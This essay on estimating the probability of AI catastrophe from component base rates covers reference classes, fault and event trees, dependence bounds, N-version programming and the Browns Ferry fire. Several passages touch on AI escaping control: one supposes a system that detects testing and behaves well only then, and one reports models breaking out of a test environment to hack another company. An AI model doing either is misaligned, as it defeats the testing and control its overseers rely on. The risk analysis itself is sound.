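# Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe from component events that have base rates

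## Why AI catastrophe is said to have no base rate, and the reply from its parts

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence causes, or does much to cause, mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. No such event has happened. Researchers, company heads and forecasters still estimate its probability, often called "p(doom)", and their estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and says the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is making a wild guess. The underlying dispute is over whether anyone can estimate the probability of something that has never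 occurred, and from what evidence.

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "catastrophe". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and counts existential risk, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a subset. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide that subset into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but can no longer influence civilisation's direction. Estimates vary considerably with the outcome chosen. One group of forecasters and experts, cited in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end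 of the century at 2.1%, and the chance of extinction at 0.38%. Mass death or lasting loss of control includes extinction, so its probability must be at least as high over the same period.

Institutions get most of the probabilities they act on by counting past events. A base rate is how often a kind of event has occurred per unit of exposure, such as car accidents per thousand driver-years. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate that rate; an insurer might use drivers of the same age in the same city. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that others have occurred. For example, a driver's chance of serious injury today is tiny, but it is large given a head-on collision.

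*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the bluntest sceptical argument, which is that the base rate of human extinction is zero and any estimate should start there. That conclusion is too hasty, because every new kind of accident had a count of zero until it first happened. The better sceptical argument is that nobody knows which cases to count.

### Three routes to a probability

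In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that AI catastrophe has no base rate. They accept that unique events can in principle be assigned probabilities, and they do not mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they object to governments acting on the results. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only by induction from past cases, deduction from a model, or appeal to personal judgement.

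Induction needs a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no event has a single correct one, so AI extinction differs from ordinary risks only in degree. The difference lies in how closely the process behind past cases resembles the process behind the next one. The resemblance is closest for coin tosses. For car accidents, the choice of data might shift an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The resemblance is weaker for geopolitical events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has observed that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, yet an analyst could class it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think the resemblance is far weaker still for AI extinction. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths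 as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it.

Deduction doesn't require past cases of an event if there is a reliable model of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for one existential risk, the impact of a large asteroid. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how frequency falls as impact energy rises. Extending that relation gives a rate for large impacts, which nobody has directly observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with a few assumptions from physics, then indicate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. The estimate is the rate of impacts above that energy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the method works because the system is purely physical,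 whereas the unknowns about AI concern technical progress and governance. The closest attempts at a model for AI rely on a guess about how much computation a human brain performs and assume that a human-level AI would need about as much, but this doesn't show whether people would lose control of it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that scientific frameworks converge on a narrow estimate for asteroids, but that for an unprecedented catastrophe the evidence never outweighs the analyst's initial assumptions.

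The remaining way to estimate the probability is by judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, with an upper quartile of 1% and a lower quartile too close to zero to see on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Researchers' answers also varied widely in a December 2024 survey quoted in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, with quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for extinction or extreme disempowerment.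 The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in her 2026 book *Prophecy* that such figures are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she suspects that the superforecasters are nearer the truth.

A forecaster's record on other questions cannot settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does so except when it is below a floor ε of 1%, and then reports 1%, which overstates some risks enormously. Events below the floor make up a fraction ε of the total. On them, the accurate forecaster's expected advantage under the logarithmic scoring rule is on the order of ε, so the advantage over all events is about ε². Random variation in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts,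 N, so the advantage becomes visible only when 1/√N is smaller than about ε². That takes around 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion.

The calculation shows that a track record cannot reveal inflated estimates of rare risks, but not that the AI estimates are inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they are because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field, and because the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes a forecast of zero without limit if the event happens. They acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to err on the low side, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants restrictions. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they judged the newer estimates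 no more rigorous than the old ones.

### Hickman's defence of numbers

In August 2024, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus answered the original essay with *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, which argues that people who decline to give a number still hold an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Many serious risks, such as nuclear escalation, lack a clear reference class, but she thinks analysts still learn something by asking how the odds would change if, say, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

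Hickman also argues that giving numbers shows how people would respond to evidence. Suppose one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person raises the estimate to one in a thousand, and the second only to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second had given it 80%. Hickman did not intend it, but the first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in a hundred thousand, ten times the person's original total. Others can spot this error only if the person states the conditional probabilities as well as the total.

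Hickman cites Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as evidence that pooled judgement can work. The forecast stood at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. That is a creditable record, but the question resolved within weeks and concerned a kind of event with many precedents, so it is little evidence of how accurate forecasts of extinction over a century are. Hickman makes a good case for stating probabilities openly, but she does not supply the grounding that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. She considers a rich set of speculative cases more useful for decisions than a robust case for a very remote danger.

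### A wider reference class

One way to ground an estimate is to place the whole event in a broader class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff identifies several classes to which the arrival of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence more capable than people) might belong. From each class he takes a frequency that could serve as an estimate of the probability of human extinction over fifty years.

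| Reference class | What he counts | Weighted mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of existing species that die out | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Extinctions per invention, adjusted for a count of zero | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects, recalls and withdrawals | 2.3% | near 0–58.5% |
| AI systems to date | Critical incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% | 0–0.1% |
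| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Estimated chance of extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

The estimate in each row depends on further choices. About half of all megafauna (large animal) species died out soon after humans reached them, so the frequency is 50% if humans are the only relevant case of a newly intelligent species. Freitas-Groff also divides this by the eight great ape species, since he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, and gets 6.25%. Dividing by 450 primate species gives 0.11%. The figure for inventions depends just as heavily on the statistical prior. He uses a standard one, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which in effect adds half an extinction and half a non-extinction to the record. After n harmless inventions, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), or 5% after nine and 0.5% after ninety-nine.

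Freitas-Groff's priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for AI control over the resources that humans now hold. He acknowledges the objection that this is "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. He offers the results as a starting point, and as such they count against the charge that concern about AI rests on speculation alone. They do not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected to a hundredfold gap among forecasters. His extinction priors differ by a factor of about 1,700, and the disagreement is now over which class to use.

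### The event divided into parts

The other way is decomposition, which divides the event into component events, looks for a reference class for each instead of for the whole, and combines their probabilities. Engineers have done this for half a century. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the practice to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident into observable failures, assigned each a probability, and combined them using fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backward from the accident to the combinations of lesser failures that would produce it, while an event tree starts with an initial fault and branches according to whether each safeguard works.

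Forecasters have defended the same approach for nuclear war. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where statistics on past experience exist, from uncertainty, where they do not. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user Jhrosenberg and a co-author concede that nuclear war is close to a textbook case of Knight's uncertainty, but argue that breaking the problem into pieces brings it "closer to risk".

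Narayanan and Kapoor's own exception works in much the same way. The asteroid estimate combines the frequency of impacts with a threshold for damage, so it doesn't require a past case of a civilisation ending. Physics justifies extrapolating from small impacts to large ones, and the main question is whether anything can justify a similar extrapolation for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also sometimes reason from parts themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they repeat that AI risk has no useful reference class. Yet to judge whether competition will lead AI firms to neglect safety, they look at self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Uber's and Cruise's programmes, and at social media, where they think market pressure served the public badly and regulators moved slowly. They derive no rates from these cases, but they do use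 them to assess one component of the catastrophe.

The reply from parts can be stated as an argument with four premises.

1. The component events belong to kinds that have happened often enough to have usable base rates.
2. The probabilities of the component events combine into the probability of the whole.
3. No step in the sequence lacks an observed frequency.
4. The listed paths include every path by which the catastrophe could occur.

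If all four hold, observed frequencies yield a probability for an event that has never happened. Each can fail separately, with different effects. If the rates come from conditions unlike those at an AI company, or the rule for combining them is faulty, the method still produces an answer, but a wrong one. If a step has no observed frequency, someone has to estimate it by judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to subjective figures applies again. If the list of paths is incomplete, the total is too low, even if every number on the list is right. Jackson and colleagues see incomplete lists as a particular problem for AI, because classical methods assume that analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance. That assumption suits a reactor with well-understood components better than an AI system whose reasoning is opaque and whose uses are open-ended.

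A short chain of events gives the premises something to work on:

1. Competition between developers shortens the testing of a new AI system.
2. A serious defect in the system's behaviour goes unnoticed.
3. The system leaves its developer's control.
4. The regulator does not act in time.
5. The harm becomes global and nobody can stop it.

Firms have cut corners under competitive pressure, software makers have shipped defects that their tests missed, and regulators have often acted late. Security breaches are a partial precedent for the loss of control, and there is now a small precedent involving AI. In July 2026, according to NPR, OpenAI said that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Only the last step, global harm that nobody can stop, has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

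The five-step chain is one of several paths to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar sequence, from a hazardous use of AI through spreading damage and failed intervention to failed recovery. They insist that each transition needs its own evidence, and they assign no probability to the result. They also describe a route in which institutions hand consequential decisions to AI systems one after another until people can't realistically take them back. This can happen without anything escaping or any defect going unnoticed, so an estimate based only on the five steps would omit it.

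Even for the single path, the historical record seldom contains the exact probabilities needed. The probability of the path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Past cases may show how often regulators act late in general, but the fourth step requires knowing how often they act late when rushed testing has missed a defect and the system is no longer under its developer's control.

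## How the probabilities of parts combine into the probability of the whole

Base rates are measured per unit of exposure, such as one company operating for one year, but an estimate of AI catastrophe usually covers decades and many companies. If an event has probability p in each of n exposures, and the exposures are independent (the outcome of one gives no information about the others), the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, if each of five AI companies had an independent 2% chance each year of losing control of a system (an invented figure), ten years would give fifty company-years, and the chance of at least one loss of control would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

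Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) do a similar calculation for American reactors in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The average plant had an estimated chance of core damage of about 1 in 20,000 a year. Across the fleet that came to about 0.005 a year, or about 0.05 over ten years. For events that can happen at any moment, they use the nearly identical formula 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate and t is the time. Simply multiplying the rate by the number of years is accurate enough while the result stays below about 0.1. Over a century, multiplying would give 0.5, while the formula gives 0.39.

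The formulas hold only if the exposures are independent, and in accident counts they often aren't. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, one analyst estimated the rate of core damage for reactors with similar containment buildings by dividing three meltdowns by 1,900 reactor-years, which gives about 0.0016 per reactor-year. All three meltdowns happened at one site in one disaster, and counting them as a single accident would cut the rate to a third of that. Siu and colleagues also object that the reactors in such a count differ too much in design and location to share one rate.

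A shared weakness also changes the AI example. Suppose nobody knows whether the companies' safeguards work. If they do, no company ever loses control, and if they don't, each company has a 4% chance of losing control each year. If both possibilities are equally likely, the average annual chance is still 2%, but the chance of at least one loss over fifty company-years falls from 64% to 44%. Dependence between exposures makes at least one failure less likely, but it usually makes it more likely that several failures all happen, as a chain of steps requires.

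### The chain rule and the two kinds of tree

The chain rule gives the joint probability of several events, meaning the probability that all of them occur:

P(A∧B∧C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A∧B)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the bar means "given". Take the first four steps of the chain set out earlier, from rushed testing to a late regulator, with invented numbers. Competition shortens the testing with probability 0.9. Given that, a serious defect goes unnoticed with probability 0.54. Given both, the system leaves its developer's control with probability 0.5, and given all three, the regulator is late with probability 0.8. An event tree lays these out from the start forward:

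```
Does competition shorten the testing?
├─ no  (0.10) ................... full testing            0.100
└─ yes (0.90)
   Does a serious defect go unnoticed?
   ├─ no  (0.46) ................ no hidden defect        0.414
   └─ yes (0.54)
      Does the system leave its developer's control?
      ├─ no  (0.50) ............. developer keeps control 0.243
      └─ yes (0.50)
         Does the regulator act in time?
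         ├─ yes (0.20) .......... regulator steps in      0.049
         └─ no  (0.80) .......... all four steps occur    0.194
```

Each figure on the right is the product of the branches that lead to it, and the five figures add up to 1.

The top branch stops too early, because full testing can miss a defect too. If it does so with probability 0.14, and the later steps are as likely as before, this second path has probability 0.1 × 0.14 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.006. A system has either had its testing shortened or not, so the two paths cannot both occur, and their probabilities add to 0.200. Reactor analysts do the same on a much larger scale. Siu and colleagues note that a plant model can contain thousands or even millions of accident sequences, whose rates sum to the rate of core damage. Where two paths can both occur, the analyst has to subtract the overlap: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) −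 P(A and B).

A fault tree works backward from the same outcome to its causes and joins them with gates. An AND gate requires every event beneath it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one.

```
System out of control and regulator late (0.24)
└─ AND
   ├─ Regulator late, given a loss of control (0.80)
   └─ System leaves its developer's control (0.30)
      └─ OR
         ├─ after shortened testing missed a defect (0.243)
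         ├─ after full testing missed a defect (0.007)
         └─ with no hidden defect, e.g. by theft (0.050)
```

Working backward identifies theft, which an analyst working forward from competition might never have considered. Including theft raises the total from 0.20 to 0.24. Engineers use the two kinds of tree together partly to catch such omissions.

### What separate rates leave open

Historical records mostly supply overall rates instead of the conditional probabilities used in the trees. In the invented example, the overall rates are 0.9 for shortened testing, 0.5 for an unnoticed defect, 0.3 for a loss of control and 0.6 for a late regulator. Multiplying them gives 0.081, whereas the event tree gave 0.194 for the same four steps, using numbers consistent with these rates. For instance, defects go unnoticed in 54% of the cases with shortened testing and 14% of the rest, which averages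 to 50%. Multiplying the overall rates is correct only if the events are independent, which the rates alone can't show.

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) represents two events as circles whose areas are their probabilities, 0.29 and 0.22. If the smaller circle lies wholly inside the larger, both events occur with probability 0.22. If the circles do not overlap, that probability is zero. Independence corresponds to an overlap of 0.0638, the product of the two areas, but there is no reason for the true overlap to have that size.

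The mathematician Maurice Fréchet worked out the limits in 1935. All the events cannot happen together more often than the rarest of them happens, so the smallest of the probabilities is an upper limit. The lower limit comes from counting misses. An event with probability p fails to happen with probability 1 − p, and the chance that at least one of n events fails to happen is at most the sum of these. Whatever is left over is the least possible chance that they all happen:

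max(0, Σp − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min p

For the four steps, Σp is 2.3 and n − 1 is 3, so the lower limit on the joint probability is 0. The upper limit is 0.3. The joint probability would be 0.3 if systems left their developers' control only when the other three steps had also occurred. It would be 0 if systems left their developers' control only when the developer already knew about every serious defect. The four base rates are compatible with any joint probability from 0 to 0.3.

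Assuming independence can cause a larger proportional error when the probabilities are small. If all four steps had a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole would be between 0.6 and 0.9, and multiplying the rates would give 0.66. If all four had a probability of 0.01, multiplying would give one in a hundred million, but the upper limit would be one in a hundred, so an analyst could underestimate the probability of the whole by a factor of a million even if every rate were right.

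Ferson and colleagues say that some analysts know dependence matters but leave it out because they have no data on it. A lack of data is not evidence of independence. When nobody can specify the dependence, Ferson and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest and highest values the combined probability could take. For a chain of steps leading to AI catastrophe, that range may run from zero to the probability of the least likely step, which is too wide to be very informative. To narrow it, the analyst needs some explanation of why the steps would or would not occur together.

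### One condition behind several failures

A common cause is a single condition that makes several component events more likely. Suppose the world is in a bad state with probability 0.1. Each of three safeguards fails with probability 0.9 in the bad state and 0.1 otherwise. The failures are independent within each state.

Averaged over both states, each safeguard fails with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. An analyst who knew only this rate and assumed the failures were independent would estimate the probability of all three failing as 0.18³, or 0.0058. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.074, about 13 times higher.

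The chain rule shows where the difference comes from. The first failure has probability 0.18. Half of these failures occur in the bad state, so after one safeguard fails, the probability of being in that state rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the next safeguard fails with probability 0.5. After two failures, the bad state has probability 0.9 and the last safeguard fails with probability 0.82. The product 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.82 is again 0.074. In this example, no failure causes another, but each is evidence of the bad state, which makes every safeguard more likely to fail.

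Nearly 99% of the joint probability comes from the bad state. Measuring the three failure rates more precisely would hardly improve the estimate, but learning that the bad state has a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would double it. A record gathered only in the ordinary state would be misleading, because it would show a failure rate of 0.1 for each safeguard, and multiplying these rates would give a joint probability of 0.001, about 74 times too low.

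### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, each team writes the same program from one specification, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million runs. Airbus used two such programs to run the A310's flap controls, with a disconnection if their outputs differed too much.

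*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million more tests. They recorded a failure if the program crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

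Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. The reported statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests, roughly a tenth as many. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

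About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. The specification was apparently not to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. Programmers had made the same mistakes about the same hard parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Others had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and forgot one of the two cases. One version failed 231 times for that reason. Another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first version also failed, so their joint failure rate equaled Fréchet's upper limit. If the two versions had failed independently, we would expect less than one joint failure in a hundred runs of a million tests each.

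Programs written at different universities also shared faults, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved versions from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the common mistakes.

The experiment covered only one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They concluded that a system built from separate versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicts, not that separate versions are useless. Advocates of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Still, the case for multiplying failure rates had assumed independence, and the first experiment designed to test that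 assumption found a large error. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, add that no experiment can establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. The same difficulty applies to catastrophes, because rarer joint failures leave fewer cases that could reveal how their parts depend on one another.

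### The Browns Ferry fire

Nuclear engineers encountered the problem in practice on 22 March 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Workers had opened a hole in a wall to run new cables and were checking a temporary seal for air leaks by holding a candle near it and watching the flame, according to NRC bulletins from the time. The seal was highly combustible and caught fire.

The room on one side of that wall held the cables for two reactors. NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence of events. The fire began at about 12:20, and about twenty minutes later the operator noticed instruments behaving strangely. He shut down the first reactor at 12:51. Three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that supplied its cooling systems. At about 1:00 the main steam valves closed, which cut off the usual way of removing heat and the remaining source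 of high-pressure cooling water. Operators opened relief valves by remote control to lower the pressure so that weaker pumps could supply water. At 6:00 in the evening they lost control of the relief valves as well, and they did not regain it until 9:50.

The Browns Ferry fire burned for about seven and a half hours and disabled all of the first reactor's emergency core cooling systems and many of the second's, according to NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013). The plant had two sets of safety equipment so that one could take over if the other failed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the fire affected both, which nobody had expected. An analyst who multiplied the two sets' failure rates would have estimated a very low probability of losing both on one afternoon. Lochbaum (2016) argues in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire showed how a common cause can defeat several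 barriers at once.

It did not defeat all of them. The water in the first reactor never fell below 1.22 metres above the fuel, and NRC records list several other ways the operators could have supplied more. Accounts differ on how close the plant came to disaster. NRC's 2013 account credits only the operators' creative action with preventing damage to the reactor, whereas according to the earlier accident record, cooling was adequate throughout. Even a severe common cause leaves some conditional probabilities below 1, and these are easy to overlook when an account concentrates on what broke.

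The fire also happened before the Reactor Safety Study was finished. Its draft, released seven months earlier, had considered large electrical fires but not quantified them. NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) explains that the final version did quantify them, and that the overall results barely changed. The study did not claim to include every conceivable common cause, only those large enough to matter. But NRC conceded there that if analysts cannot find all the significant common causes, they cannot say they have found all the significant contributors to risk. A tree that omits a significant dependence between events is therefore also incomplete.

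### What could act as a common cause in the AI chain

There seem to be no measurements of how strongly the steps of the AI chain depend on one another, so the argument that they share a common cause relies on how such a cause would work. Competitive pressure is the obvious candidate. The chain already includes it as the reason for shortened testing, but it could also lead a company to spend less on security, and a government that fears falling behind other countries may be slow to restrain its own companies. An example with invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect. The example assumes that an intense race is under way half the time, that the four overall rates are the same as before, and that the steps are independent of one another both when there is a race and when there isn't.

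| Step | Intense race | Weaker competition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing shortened | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Defect unnoticed | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| System leaves control | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Regulator late | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All four | 0.274 | 0.010 | 0.142 |

The joint probability is 0.142, about 1.8 times the independent figure of 0.081. This factor is far smaller than the 13 in the example of the three safeguards, because these steps are likely to begin with and the joint probability cannot exceed Fréchet's upper limit of 0.3. A common cause therefore raises the joint probability by a much larger factor when the individual failures are rare than when they are common.

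A very capable AI system could be a stronger common cause than competition. If it can recognise when it is being tested, it can behave well during the tests, and a serious defect goes unnoticed. The same abilities would help it find gaps in its developer's security and act faster than a regulator can. The safeguards at each step would then face the same opponent. Most historical rates for defects, breaches and late regulation come from technology that was not working against the people in charge of it, so they may not apply to a system that is. Base rates for the other steps also do not show whether a system with such abilities will exist.

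Shared tools could also lead to shared mistakes. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again, now that language models have made them easy to produce. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities made the same mistakes, and several programs from one model may well share mistakes more often. In safety work, a developer that uses one model to write both a system's code and its tests could easily end up with tests that miss exactly the faults in the code. Knight and Leveson's result makes this plausible, but it concerned people, and how far it carries over to language models would have to be tested.

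An analyst who multiplies the correct conditional probabilities under the chain rule has already accounted for these influences, and correcting for them again would count them twice. For example, the probability that a regulator is late, given rushed testing, a hidden defect and an escaped system, already reflects any competition that tends to accompany those events. The correction is needed when the analyst starts from the overall rate of each event.

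### When one failure makes the next less likely

Dependence can also lower the joint probability, most plausibly because an early failure alerts people who can prevent the later ones. Suppose regulators are late 60% of the time overall but only 20% of the time after a system has visibly left its developer's control. If the other steps are independent, the four together have probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.027. That is a third of the independent figure and a seventh of the event tree's result under the assumption that regulators do worse in such a crisis.

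The Browns Ferry fire supports the idea that people learn from failures. The NRC responded with sweeping reforms to fire detection, prevention and suppression. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*, new fire regulations followed in 1980 to stop a single fire from doing such widespread damage. Siu and colleagues warn that a major accident could prompt enough changes to make the old accident rate obsolete. They also report that studies from the mid-1990s implied a 0.1 chance of core damage somewhere in the United States over ten years, twice the later estimate. They attribute the fall partly to changes at the plants and partly to better models, so not all of it reflects safer plants.

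Learning from the Browns Ferry fire was incomplete. Thirty-six years later, the Center for Public Integrity's *After decades, preventable fire hazards persist at Alabama reactor* reported that fires were still breaking out at American nuclear plants nearly ten times a year. Browns Ferry had just received a serious safety finding over a stuck valve that could have disabled an emergency cooling system during a fire.

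Whether one failure makes another more or less likely depends on the time between them. Over a few hours the fire made each further failure more likely, but over the following years it made another such fire less likely. The fire also impaired warnings, because some control panel lights gave false readings while the equipment behind them was failing. In the AI chain, a warning helps only if someone sees it and has time to act before the next step. An unnoticed defect gives no warning, but a loss of control may give one if the developer detects and promptly discloses it. The relevant base rate for the regulator is then its record after visible failures, over periods as short as the emergency would allow. An average over all its decisions could be too high or too low.

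## What the rates of laboratory accidents, software defects and security breaches measure

Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe from component events rests first on the premise that those events have usable base rates. Of these components, laboratory accidents, software defects and security breaches have the most data. Their rates apply to an AI developer only if the factors that cause such events are similar in the developer's work and in the activities where the rates were measured.

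### Laboratory accidents

Laboratories try to contain the dangerous pathogens they study, so their failures are a physical precedent for an AI system leaving its developer's control. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) draws on journals, databases and news reports. It reports 309 infections acquired in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from containment. Four of the escapes stayed within the laboratory, while the largest, from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, caused 10,528 infections.

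None of these counts has a denominator, because nobody knows how many laboratories or workers the reports were drawn from. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) notes that even the number of laboratories at the second-highest safety level was officially unknown, though it was several thousand. The counts also depend on who publishes. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, and one outbreak of *Salmonella* among students and laboratory employees in 38 states accounts for 109. Blacksell and colleagues warn that they may have found only a small part of the total, because reporting is not compulsory worldwide.

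*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. The list mixes accidents with deliberate releases and missing specimens, and it has no denominator either. A 2019 review of medical papers had found only three of the 71. About two in five date from 2003 to 2006, the years for which a group called the Sunshine Project had requested safety records from American universities. Manheim and Lewis think earlier events are scarce more because records were poor than because laboratories were safer, although research on these pathogens also expanded after 2001. They call their list a lower bound because workers, laboratories and governments all have reasons to keep accidents quiet.

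Canada is one of the few countries where a rate can be calculated, because its law requires licensed facilities to report exposures to all but the least dangerous pathogens. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents under 1,052 active licences, or 67.5 per thousand licences in a year. The average for 2016–2023 was 55.5. An exposure may be no more than a needle prick or a culture opened on an ordinary bench. Only one of the 71 incidents led to a confirmed infection, and two more to suspected infections. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.6% of the 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024 developed no infection.

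Even the rate per licence is hard to interpret, because a licence may cover a small laboratory or a large one, and the Canadian data do not include the size of the workforce. Some facilities still fail to report incidents, and Tran and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many are missing. They also think the recent rise may be partly due to facilities becoming more familiar with the reporting system.

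Someone could easily calculate a false rate from American figures. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the pathogens and toxins that most threaten public health and agriculture, had 230 registered organisations in 2024 and received 273 reports of releases. Dividing reports by organisations gives 1.2 releases per organisation. But many reports come from unregistered organisations, which sent 127 of the 193 reports in 2018, according to an official document quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs*. A "release" in these reports includes a worker's exposure inside the building, and none of the 273 caused an illness. The program recorded one sick worker from 215 reports in 2023.

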